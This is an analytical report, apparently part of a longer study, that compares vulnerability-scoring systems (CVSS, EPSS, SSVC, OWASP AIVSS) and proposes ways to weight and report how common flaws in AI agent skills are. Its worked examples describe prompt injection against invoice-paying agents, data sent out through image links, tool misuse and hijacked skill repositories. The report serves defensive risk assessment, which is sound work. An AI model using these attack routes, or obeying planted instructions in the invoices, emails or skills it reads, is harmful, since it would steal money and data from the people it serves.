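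Older evidence suggests a shortage of exploits wasn't the main limit on attacks. Allodi and Massacci found in 2013 that only 4% of flaws with nothing more than published demonstration code appeared in Symantec's record of attacks. However, demonstration code often needs a lot of work before it works reliably in attacks, and AI now makes that work much easier.

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, were an early test of whether attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. Researchers found the flaws with the help of AI models, and word leaked before the emergency fixes came out on 21 October 2026. Many people expected the attackers to be faster, and TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's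 deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

This is some evidence against the idea that every serious flaw now immediately leads to widespread attacks. But five days is a short time, quiet break-ins may take months to discover, and the alarm probably led many sites to patch unusually fast. A flaw in less famous software wouldn't get that response. EPSS and KEV wouldn't establish whether attacks on real systems were widespread, since both can count an attack on a decoy as exploitation.

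EPSS's developers could check whether the old rates still hold by repeating, with attacks from late 2026, a comparison they made when building the third version. Training on six months of attacks worked about as well then as training on three years, which suggests that attackers' habits were changing slowly. The new comparison could look separately at flaws nobody had exploited before. If the model trained only on recent months now does clearly better, the older attack records have become a poor guide.

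## Adjusting scores for deployment context

A forecast of attacks covers everybody's systems, so the owner of one installation also needs to know whether attackers can reach it and what they could do there. In software, owners can add this information by filling in optional CVSS metrics, which change the score, or by using SSVC, which gives them a priority or a deadline.

### Optional answers in CVSS

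*Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (FIRST, 2023) divides the optional metrics that affect the score into two groups, threat and environmental. The threat group has one metric, exploit maturity. Its value is "attacked" if somebody has reported an attempted attack or if tools exist that make attacks easy, "proof of concept" if only demonstration code is public, and "unreported" if there is neither. If the metric is left blank, it counts as "attacked". FIRST says in its user guide that only 3% to 5% of CVEs have known exploits, so this default is too pessimistic for most flaws.

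With the environmental metrics, a company can replace any base answer with one that fits its own network and rate how much secrecy, trustworthiness and availability matter for the affected machine. FIRST's example is a screen showing a cafeteria menu, which rates low on all three. These metrics can also raise a score, for example when a flaw requires administrator rights and the company gives those rights to everyone.

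FIRST's guide adjusts the score of one flaw step by step. The flaw gives an attacker complete control of a network device:

| What the company adds | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.3 | CVSS-B |
| A firewall limits attacks to the local network | 8.7 | CVSS-BE |
| An intrusion prevention system also recognises the attack | 7.7 | CVSS-BE |
| The attacker also needs administrator rights and a user's deliberate help | 5.4 | CVSS-BE |
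| Nobody has reported an exploit or an attack | 2.0 | CVSS-BTE |

The letters in a CVSS label stand for base, threat and environmental, so a score with threat information but no environmental information is labeled CVSS-BT. If the company can also limit the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the final score falls to 0.1.

The labels help readers avoid comparing a 9.3 that assumes the worst with a 5.4 that accounts for a company's defences. But a score gets the "E" even if it includes only one environmental answer, and the label doesn't show whether anyone checked that the firewall works. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so readers can at least see which answers they changed.

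### How often people use the optional answers

Rapid7 (2023), a security company, wrote that only the base group had been "in practical use" before version 4.0, mainly because the optional metrics require time and staff. This seems to conflict with the survey by Wunder and colleagues, in which 55% of participants used the optional scores at work. However, the survey recruited active CVSS users, and someone who adjusts a few important scores a year could truthfully report using them. Neither source gives the share of flaws for which companies fill in the metrics, which would be more useful.

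That share is probably low. NVD doesn't provide these answers, and outsiders can't supply the environmental ones because they depend on the company's own network. FIRST recommends starting with threat information, which companies can download for free, and describes scores with only environmental additions as rare.

### One flaw in two organizations

CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* presents an SSVC decision tree, as a table, for organizations deciding how quickly to install a patch. They consider whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much it would harm people and the organization's work.

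Suppose an architecture firm and a hospital use the same file-sharing program, and attackers are exploiting a flaw in it with an automated attack. The flaw's CVSS base score is the same for both. The firm keeps old drawings in the program on a tightly controlled internal network. Its exposure is "small" and the human impact is "low", so the result is "scheduled", meaning the firm can install the patch during regular maintenance. The hospital uses the program to receive scans over the internet, and an outage could stop essential work and injure patients. Its exposure is "open" and the human impact is "high", so the result is "immediate", which can mean pausing normal operations to install the patch.

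If the hospital put the program behind an effective firewall, its exposure would drop to "controlled" and the result would drop to "out-of-cycle", one step below "immediate". CERT/CC warns that the reduced exposure lasts only until somebody changes the firewall rule.

CISA's 2026 directive uses a simpler table. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the table's 16 combinations of answers. If a flaw isn't in KEV but attackers can automate the exploit and gain total control, an agency has three days to fix a machine exposed to the public and 60 days to fix one that isn't. Once CISA adds the flaw to KEV, the deadline for both is three days, and the agency must also check whether attackers have broken in. The news site ComplianceHub reports that agencies must start meeting these deadlines on 7 December 2026.

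These tables make it easy to see which answer changed the result, but they depend on expert judgement as much as CVSS does. CERT/CC presents its table as an example. Only three of its 72 combinations lead to "immediate", and an organization that finds this too lenient can change the table.

### A read-only assistant and an agent that pays invoices

Some of the information needed to adjust a score is different for an agent than for other software. A firewall doesn't protect an email agent from a hostile message, because the message arrives as ordinary mail. The owner needs to know who can write the material the agent reads, what private data the agent can see, whether it can act or send data out, what permissions it has, whether a person approves its actions, and what other defences it has.

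Two hypothetical agents run on the same model and read incoming invoices. Both have the same flaw, which makes them obey 2% of planted instructions to replace a supplier's bank details with a thief's.

| Context | Read-only assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Invoices from anybody | Invoices from anybody |
| Private data | Invoices and bank details | Invoices and bank details |
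| Ability to act or send data out | Writes summaries for an employee | Pays suppliers |
| Permissions | Reads one mailbox | Reads one mailbox and pays up to $5,000 per invoice |
| Human approval | An employee makes each payment | None |
| Defences | A filter for hostile text | The same filter |

Suppose 200 hostile invoices a year get through the filter, each for $5,000. Both agents have the same attack success rate, 2%, so each will obey about four. The payment agent loses $20,000. The read-only assistant puts the wrong account number in four summaries, and if employees catch nine out of ten such errors, the expected loss is $2,000.

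The company could reduce the payment agent's loss to $2,000 by limiting payments to $500, or by having an employee review each payment and catch nine in ten of the false ones. Review works only if the employee compares the account number with the supplier's own records, because an employee who sees only the agent's summary will approve the thief's number.

A claim that an assistant is read-only also needs checking. An assistant that can load images from the web can send data out, because an image's address can contain the data an attacker wants to steal.

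CERT/CC's table is too coarse to separate these two agents. Prompt injection is a well-known method with public examples, and strangers can reach both mailboxes. If attackers can automate the attack, the table rates both agents "scheduled" when the human impact is low or medium. The payment agent moves up to "out-of-cycle" only if the impact is high, for example because the thefts could cause critical financial harm. Assessors might disagree about whether attackers can "reliably" automate an attack that works 2% of the time. CISA's table handles unreliable attacks a little better, because its definition of "partial" technical impact includes a low chance of total control.

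### Older scoring systems applied to language models

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests whether existing scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. The researchers collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and attempts to copy a model. Three language models, including GPT-4o, scored every attack under CVSS, SSVC and two other systems. The researchers averaged the models' answers and reviewed the reasoning.

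The scores hardly varied from one attack to another. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the questions, especially those with fixed answers like the ones in CVSS, don't suit this kind of attack.

The conclusion is plausible, but low variation is weak evidence for it, since random scores would vary a lot and still be useless. Showing that the scores should have differed would require an independent measure of which attacks are worse. Averaging three models' answers also tends to reduce the variation. The severity of an attack on a language model depends heavily on what the model is connected to, so a description of the attack alone may give an assessor little information about its severity.

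The researchers checked their method on nine CVEs that people had already scored. The models' CVSS answers matched exactly for seven of the nine, which is impressive unless the models reproduced the published scores from their training data. Their SSVC answers matched completely for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the few differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. That could explain why two flaws went from "active" exploitation to "proof of concept", but it is a poor explanation for the three where the models changed the technical impact from total to partial.

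### How AIVSS works

The most developed attempt to score agents' context is AIVSS, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to 19 March 2026. It starts with a flaw's CVSS version 4.0 score and adds an uplift for features of the agent that could make the flaw worse:

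uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of ten answers, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
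| Language | Takes only structured input | Plain language for search and questions | Plain language drives its plans and tools |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Bases decisions on broad signals |
| Non-determinism | Always behaves the same way | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial records | Nobody can trace its reasons |
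| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles freely |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex group |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own instructions or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if there is a proof of concept and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. Without other information, assessors use 0.97 for threat and 1.00 for mitigation.

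In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to a publicly available agent, which uses its access to programming tools to infect the company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4. The agent gets 0.5 for persistence and for self-modification and 1 for everything else, a total of 9:

uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52

AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 = 9.92, rounded to 9.9

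Some parts of the invoice agents' context table have direct counterparts in AIVSS. Approval comes under autonomy, permissions come under tools and identity, and defences have their own multiplier. But none of the ten factors covers whether strangers can write what the agent reads, or how sensitive its data is, so assessors have to express both through the CVSS answers.

All ten factors count equally, so long-term memory adds as much to the score as the power to act without approval. OWASP publishes a table of the factors that matter most for each type of risk, but the formula doesn't use it.

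OWASP's scoring system raises a flaw's score if the agent is non-deterministic. There is a case for this, since unpredictable agents are harder to test and repair, but non-determinism can also make a flaw harder to exploit, and an attack that works only some of the time is less useful to the attacker. CVSS version 4.0 instead lowers the score if an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and may take several tries.

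### Changing the inputs

If attackers were exploiting the tool-misuse flaw, the threat multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1.00 and the score would still be 9.9. If nobody had a working exploit, the score would be 9.7. The change is small because the multiplier applies only to the uplift, which can't exceed 0.6 when the CVSS score is 9.4. Exploitation has a larger effect on the final score when the CVSS score is lower. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1 and a factor sum of 8, the lack of a working exploit lowers the result from 9.4 to 8.3.

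Evidence of attacks changes the probability of exploitation far more than it changes an AIVSS score. If EPSS is well calibrated, flaws that score 0.9 are exploited 90 times as often as flaws that score 0.01. AIVSS scores aren't probabilities, so they needn't vary by the same ratio, but they should at least help people choose what to fix first. AIVSS gives the tool-misuse flaw a score of 9.7, although it has no known exploit, and gives 9.4 to an actively exploited flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1 and a factor sum of 8. Both are "critical", and OWASP says to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so the evidence of attacks has no effect on the priority.

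CVSS itself gives this information more weight. In FIRST's example, learning that nobody had reported an exploit lowered the score from 5.4 to 2.0.

OWASP treats a proof of concept almost like an attack because attackers need little work to use one against an agent. A prompt injection is often just text that they can copy, and AI can turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. But for ordinary software, a proof of concept used to be a poor sign of real attacks. In Allodi and Massacci's 2013 data, Symantec had seen attacks on most of the flaws in exploit kits but on very few of those with only a proof of concept.

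OWASP may be right that this gap has narrowed for agents. But its argument is about how easily attackers could use a proof of concept, and attackers also need a reason to use it. Very few of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were attempts to steal data.

Permissions and approval also have only small effects on the AIVSS score. Suppose the invoice flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1 in both agents, to isolate the effect of the ten factors. On one reasonable set of answers, the read-only assistant has a factor sum of 3 and the payment agent has a sum of 5. Their AIVSS scores are 7.9 and 8.5, both "high". Adding human approval to the payment agent reduces its sum to 4 and its score to 8.2, even though approval cut the expected loss by 90% in the example. A careful assessor would also give the read-only assistant lower CVSS impact ratings, but then most of the difference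 between the two agents' scores would come from CVSS, not the ten factors.

The mitigation factor matters much more, because it applies to the whole score. If the assessor also counts human approval as a partial mitigation, the payment agent's score drops from 8.2 to 6.8, which is "medium". The rules are unclear on whether one safeguard can count twice.

A flaw with partial mitigation can score at most 8.3, and one with strong mitigation at most 6.7. Strong mitigation lowers the score for tool misuse from 9.9 to 6.6, for example. A single choice among three levels of mitigation can therefore rule out a "critical" or even a "high" rating, whatever the other answers are. It can also lower the score below the original CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a "baseline risk floor".

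OWASP says it set the minimum at 0.67 because no defence can remove all the risk from an unpredictable agent. It calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report how well their defences work. Assuming weak defences by default also makes sense while so few have been properly tested.

### Scores near the top of the scale

OWASP works through one scenario for each of its ten main agent risks, using the default multipliers:

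| Risk | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Exploitation of a coordinating agent | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Unsafe control of critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain attack | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
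| Untraceable actions | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

CVSS rates three of the ten as critical, while AIVSS rates seven as critical and the other three as high. The CVSS scores span 7.3 points, compared with 2.9 for AIVSS.

OWASP chose scenarios that illustrate serious risks, so scores for an ordinary collection of flaws might spread out more, but the formula would still push many of them towards the top. With the default multipliers, a factor sum of 8 closes 78% of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. For an agent with a factor sum of 7, every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more becomes critical. A security team that owns several such agents would get little help from these scores in deciding what to fix first.

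In OWASP's goal-manipulation scenario, an attacker gradually leads an assistant to give inaccurate answers. OWASP gives the assistant 0 for tools and rates the technical impact as low, yet the uplift raises the score from 2.1 to 7.1. Natural language, memory and unpredictability add as much to the total as they would for an agent that could spend money.

In such cases, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, arguing that patching the flaw alone won't reduce the AIVSS risk much. This is sensible for prompt injection, which rarely has a patch, but wrong for an ordinary bug, because a patch that removes the bug leaves nothing for the agent to make worse.

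### Arithmetic and testing

OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores, for the same reason that averaging CVSS scores is unsound. But the AIVSS formula has the same problem, since it adds up ten ranked answers and multiplies the total by the gap between a CVSS score and 10. In its scoring rules, OWASP says the decimals reflect the "mathematical rigour" of the calculation, but the inputs are arbitrary, and exact arithmetic doesn't correct for that.

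OWASP also recommends using severity bands instead of decimal scores, but a small difference in judgment can still change the band. In the memory-manipulation scenario, raising one factor from 0.5 to 1 would raise the score from 8.9 to 9.1 and move the flaw from high to critical. Two assessors could easily differ by that much on how traceable an agent's decisions are, for example.

Readers may not be able to tell where such a disagreement comes from, because AIVSS reports a single number and recording the factor sum and multipliers is optional. A 9.9 could come from a careful assessment or from leaving both multipliers at their defaults. OWASP could fix this by requiring assessors to report the inputs with the score and by adding a label like CVSS-B for scores that use the defaults.

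According to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), version 1.0 of AIVSS was due in 2026, but version 0.8 still appears to be the latest. The ten worked examples in version 0.8 are scenarios that illustrate the formula, so they can't show whether higher scores go with more attacks or larger losses. A useful test would check whether AIVSS ranks agent flaws with known outcomes better than CVSS alone does. If it doesn't, assessors could skip the ten questions AIVSS adds.

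OWASP is working on an SSVC tree for agents, to use with AIVSS. A tree could branch directly on whether strangers can write to the agent and whether it can spend money, and give those answers more weight than the agent's memory or style of input. It would also be easier to correct, because changing the result for one combination of answers wouldn't change the others.

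## Building and reporting a weighted prevalence figure

AIVSS multiplies ranked answers, so its result has no unit. If we instead multiply a number of installations by a series of probabilities, we get a number of installations, which anyone can later compare with what attackers did. Most of the possible mistakes come before the multiplication.

### Deciding what to count

A marketplace operator might ask how many of its users' installations attackers will exploit next year, or how many skill authors it needs to contact about repairs. The answers could differ a thousandfold, yet either could appear in a headline as the number of vulnerable skills. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells people who test language models to decide on their purpose and define exactly what they are measuring before they start. The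 same advice applies to surveys.

The population should be a list that others could rebuild, with a date and a note of what the researchers left out. Holzbauer and colleagues found 32,896 skills listed on SkillsDirectory but retrieved only 17,611, mostly because they omitted one collection of 13,304. A rate reported for SkillsDirectory from these data would cover just over half of its listings. The date matters because the marketplaces are new. Liu and colleagues expect their December 2025 rates to be unstable, since marketplaces may start vetting skills and attackers may discover them.

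The next step is to choose the unit to count, which could be skills, repositories, installations or users. As we saw earlier, the same alerts covered 19% of skills but 46% of repositories.

The flaw also needs a definition narrow enough for two people to apply it the same way. Holzbauer and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,984 skills that found critical flaws, such as malware, in 13.4% and lesser problems, such as access keys left in the code, in 36.82%. The two figures differ only because they use different definitions of a flaw. NIST warns that claims about AI often don't match what a test measured, as when a score on maths problems is presented as a claim about mathematical reasoning. Reporting the risky patterns found by a scan as "vulnerabilities" creates the same mismatch.

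### From flagged skills to affected installations

Some of a scanner's findings are false alarms. The scanner's precision is the probability that a finding is real, and reviewers can estimate it by checking a random sample of the flagged skills. The sample has to come from the same list that the survey counts. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the pattern search alone had a precision of 71.4%, and adding the language model's review raised it to 86.7%. Applying the higher figure to the longer, unreviewed list would overestimate the number of real flaws.

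Precision does not account for flaws that the scanner missed. To include those, reviewers also need to check some unflagged skills and apply the kind of error correction used for the 26.1% figure.

We can then weight each skill by its installations:

weighted prevalence = installations of skills with the flaw ÷ installations of all skills

A hypothetical marketplace has 1,000 skills with 500,000 installations in total. A scanner flags Flaw A in 200 skills with 50 installations each, and Flaw B in five skills with 20,000 installations each. Before any correction for false alarms, Flaw A affects 20% of skills but 2% of installations, while Flaw B affects 0.5% of skills but 20% of installations.

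Real installation counts are also very uneven. Only 755 of the 62,219 scanned skills on Skills.sh had more than 1,000 installations. Among the Skills.sh skills that an attacker could hijack through an abandoned repository, the median had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. People try a skill once and forget it, and a marketplace may not count copies installed by other routes. The number of installations active in the past month would be a better weight, if the marketplace has that number.

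### Expected exploited installations

The remaining factors turn affected installations into a forecast for a stated period:

expected exploited installations = installations × P(finding is real) × share reachable × P(attack) × P(success)

Here the period is a year. P(attack) is the chance that somebody attacks a given reachable installation at least once during the year, and P(success) is the chance that at least one of those attacks works. All the numbers below are invented:

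| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Skills flagged | 200 | 5 |
| Installations per skill | 50 | 20,000 |
| Total installations | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Probability that the finding is real | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share reachable | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability of attack | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Probability of success | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected exploited installations | 1 | 450 |

Flaw A appears in 40 times as many skills as Flaw B, but Flaw B's weighted figure is 450 times as large as Flaw A's. That 450 is the product of a factor of 10 from installations, 5 from the success rates, and 9 from the other three rows combined.

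Published scores rarely measure the quantities in this formula. An EPSS score is the chance that attackers will use a flaw somewhere, so a flaw that scores 0.9 could still have a tiny chance of being used against any particular installation.

Benchmarks usually report attack success rates for a single attempt, but the formula needs the chance of success over the whole year, which can be much higher if attackers keep trying.

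The period can cause trouble too. Hellsten and colleagues converted 30-day EPSS scores to yearly ones for their power-grid study:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365/30)

A 30-day probability of 0.01 converts to 0.115 over a year. The conversion assumes that the score stays constant, which its source describes as naive. Like LEV, it overestimates the probability if attackers keep returning to the same targets.

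### How much the ranking depends on guesses

For most agent flaws, the probability of attack is the weakest number in the formula, because hardly anybody has data on it. We can see how much this matters by making it ten times smaller and ten times larger:

| Probability of attack | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the estimate | 0.1 | 45 |
| As estimated | 1 | 450 |
| Ten times the estimate | 10 | 4,500 |

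Flaw B still ranks first if the estimate for A is ten times too low and the estimate for B is ten times too high, because the corrected figures are 10 for A and 45 for B. If the success rates are also wrong by the same factor in the same directions, A rises to 100 and B falls to 4.5, so A ranks first.

The totals are much less certain than the ranking. An operator can use this table to choose which flaw to fix first, but a range from 45 to 4,500 is too wide to help an insurer much in setting a price.

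Errors also build up as we multiply. Suppose the last three factors for Flaw A (reachability, attack and success) could each be three times too high or too low. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the true value could be as low as 0.04 or as high as 27, against our estimate of 1. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical combined error is a factor of about 3^√3, or 6.7, which gives a range of 0.15 to 6.7. The narrower range applies only if the errors are independent, which they probably aren't if the same optimistic analyst guessed all three factors.

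Manual review can quickly remove some of the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues' reviewers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill, so one person could check all five of Flaw B's skills in less than three hours instead of relying on an estimated probability of 0.9. If all five findings are real, the expected number of exploited installations is 500, and if one is a false alarm, it is 400. Checking Flaw A's 200 skills would take 50 to 100 hours, so checking a random sample makes more sense.

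### Severity in its own column

If severity is recorded in ranked categories, multiplying the result by a severity score would give a single overall number that depends on how we number the categories. Averages of CVSS scores have the same problem.

A CVSS base score already includes how easy the attack is, so multiplying it by the probability of success would count ease of attack twice.

Money is different because a loss of $200 is twice a loss of $100. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) illustrates why this matters with a pass-or-fail test that can't distinguish a loss of ¥50 from one of ¥40,000. If each exploited installation costs ¥50 under Flaw B and ¥40,000 under Flaw A, the expected losses are ¥22,500 for B and ¥40,000 for A. Flaw A is now more expensive, although it affects only one installation and Flaw B affects 450.

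We should use reliable loss figures like these when we have them. The same paper scores leaked information separately from lost money, on a scale that weights credentials more heavily than personal information. Any conversion between a stolen password and a sum in yuan would be hard to defend, so the best option for a survey is usually to report a severity category next to the expected number.

### Where the multiplication breaks

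The formula is correct only if each probability applies to the installations left after the previous step. Analysts often multiply averages from different studies, which can produce a large error when the factors are related.

Flaw B has 45,000 installations that are both real and reachable. Suppose half belong to hobbyists and half to companies. Attackers try 0.1% of the hobbyists and 3.9% of the companies, so the average is still 2%. Attacks work on 90% of hobbyists and 10% of companies, so the average is still 50%. The expected number of exploited installations is:

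22,500 × 0.001 × 0.9 + 22,500 × 0.039 × 0.1 = 108

If the companies are the easy targets instead, the same sum gives 792. The averages are the same in both cases, so multiplying them gives 450 each time, which is wrong. Calculating each group separately and adding the results gives the correct figure.

Defences are easy to count twice. If a filter stops 80% of hostile messages and the testers left it on when they measured Flaw B's success rate, the 0.5 already includes its effect. An analyst who then cuts the probability of attack by 80% to account for the filter will report 90 exploited installations instead of 450. Analysts should count each defence in only one factor and state which one in the report.

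Two defences may also fail together. If a filter and a human reviewer each miss 10% of hostile messages, 1% will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated. If the same well-written messages fool both, up to 10% could get through.

A shared cause of failure can make the average misleading without changing it. If attacks on Flaw B's 45,000 installations are independent, the yearly total will almost always fall between 400 and 500. But suppose the only realistic attack is to take over the skills' common source and send everybody a malicious update, which has a 1% chance of happening. The expected number is still 450, but the actual number will be either zero or 45,000. This scenario is plausible, since the 121 hijackable skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found all pointed to seven repositories.

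### The case against weighting

Guessed weights can make a figure look better supported than it is. They also give a company an easy way to make a problem look small. An analyst can cut Flaw B from 450 to 28 by halving each of the four probabilities, and no single change would look unreasonable. Publishing the factors separately helps, because readers can replace the ones they don't believe. If nobody has any evidence about a factor, it is better to stop the calculation before applying it.

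Stopping the calculation after reachability gives 1,000 exposed installations for Flaw A and 45,000 for Flaw B. This figure doesn't depend on guesses about attackers, and it also addresses much of the objection that attackers adapt. If the operator fixes Flaw B, attackers may turn to Flaw A, and its 1% probability of attack will be out of date. But they can reach only 1,000 installations. Even if they attacked all of them, a 10% success rate would give 100 victims, fewer than the 450 expected from leaving Flaw B unfixed. The operator should therefore still fix B first, then recalculate A. For most agent flaws today, the number of exposed installations would make a better headline figure than a forecast of attacks.

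Averages also hide rare disasters. A flaw in one skill with 40 installations, all at electricity companies, would rank near the bottom of any list weighted by installations. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same point about benchmark scores, noting that safety engineers may prefer a system that fails fairly often but harmlessly to one that fails rarely but catastrophically. The paper calls for evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average.

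A worst case is the right figure when the harm is irreversible, when one event could hit every installation, or when the reader owns a single installation that somebody has a strong reason to attack. It needs limits to be useful, such as "an attacker who can send email but has no password", because without them it is always total loss.

Developers object for a different reason: weighting hides how many repairs they need to make. Flaw A may cause only one expected victim, but about 100 of the 200 flagged skills actually have it and need fixing. That many copies of one mistake suggest that the developers all used the same bad template. A skill with few users today could also have 20,000 next year. A plain count is the right figure for planning repairs, finding common mistakes, and checking whether a marketplace's new skills are getting better.

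### What existing guidance covers

The closest official guidance is NIST's draft AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. In its January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft tells evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to limit their claims to what the benchmark covers. The draft also suggests publishing results for individual test items, which would let readers reweight them.

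The Princeton researchers think the draft should go further. They want evaluators to report how much results vary between runs, and they ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. They also want claims to specify whether a person will supervise the agent, because a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant whose work somebody checks but far too low for one that acts alone.

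Other official documents do not provide agent security figures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, excludes adversarial testing, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its guidance. It does recommend checking automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample, which would also be useful for skill scanners. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft set of terms for attacks on agents, including attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. Security researchers could use these terms to describe their threat models consistently.

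Researchers have made more specific proposals. *SoK* (2026), a review of security research on groups of agents, recommends including the unit in the name of an attack success rate, such as "per-message" or "per-run", and defining what counts as a success. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) asks for results against both attackers who adapt to the defences and those who don't. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes a report template with 95% confidence intervals, a threat model, the agent's tools and defences, and records of typical failures.

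*AgentXploit* (2026), a paper on automated searches for flaws in agent software, comes closest to what a prevalence survey needs. It recommends reporting separately how often a search finds a known attack path, how many of its candidates are correct, and how many exploits a checking program confirms. Reporting only confirmed exploits may hide how many false leads people had to read first.

### What to disclose

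Combining these proposals with the steps above gives a short list. The entries are for the invented Flaw B:

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and period | How many installations will attackers exploit in 2027? |
| Population, date and exclusions | All 1,000 skills listed on 1 December 2026, with no exclusions |
| Unit | Installations active in the past 30 days |
| Definition of the flaw | The skill runs commands that it finds in web pages |
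| Detection | Scanner, version and threshold, and how many flagged and unflagged skills people checked |
| Source of each probability | Measured here, borrowed from another study, or guessed |
| Attack tests | Attacker's knowledge, attempts allowed, defences switched on, and what counted as success |
| Severity | High, because an attacker can read private files |
| Shared causes | All five skills copy the same code |

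People will probably resist the row on sources most, since few like to publish the word "guessed". That row would also help readers most in judging how far to trust the total.

Each result needs its own line, because a reader who sees only the last one can't tell where the number came from. Suppose reviewers checked 40 of Flaw A's skills and confirmed 20, which gives a 95% range of about 35% to 65%. For Flaw B, they confirmed four skills and couldn't agree on the fifth. Reachability is between 10% and 30% for A and between 30% and 70% for B. The probability of attack could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and the success rates are unchanged.

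| Installations | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Confirmed, or projected from a checked sample | 3,500 to 6,500 | 80,000 to 100,000 |
| Confirmed and reachable | 350 to 1,950 | 24,000 to 70,000 |
| Expected to be exploited within a year | 0.04 to 20 | 24 to 7,000 |
| Known to have been exploited | 0 | 12 |

The last two lines should never be merged, because one is a forecast and the other is a record. A zero in the record also needs a note on who was monitoring these installations. If nobody was, the entry should be "unknown" instead of "0".

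### Three published claims, rewritten

The same rules can repair figures that are already in circulation. Each version on the right keeps to what the researchers measured:

| Claim as people repeat it | What the study shows |
|---|---|
| 26.1% of agent skills are vulnerable | In December 2025, an automated scan flagged 26.1% of 31,132 English-language skills from two marketplaces for at least one of 14 risky patterns. Nearly half of the flagged skills had only low-severity patterns. |
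| Only 0.52% of skills are suspicious | Two scanners had both flagged 2,887 pairs of a skill and a repository. After a language model read part of each repository, 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. |
| Every AI model can be broken | In a three-week prize competition, people who could see the agent's responses succeeded at least once against each of 13 models. About 3% of their 271,588 attempts worked. |

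The first claim should also include Liu and colleagues' range of 23% to 30%. They calculate that excluding security-testing skills, which look dangerous by design, would lower the estimate to 24.8%. A short headline could use "scanner flags 26% of skills", which is accurate and no longer than the original.

The 0.52% figure depends on the rule for calling a pair suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues also scored how well each repository supported its skill, and 121 pairs (4.2%) scored below 40 out of 100. If they had called those pairs suspicious, the figure would have been eight times as high. The whole check cost about $24, so anyone repeating it could afford to read many more than three code files per repository and report the results under both rules.

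The competition claim is true of the 13 models, but "can be broken" leaves out the number of attempts. A report should also give the per-attempt rate and its range across models (0.5% to 8.5%). To estimate the chance that an attacker will harm a particular user, we would also need to know how many hostile messages reach the user's agent and what the agent has permission to do.
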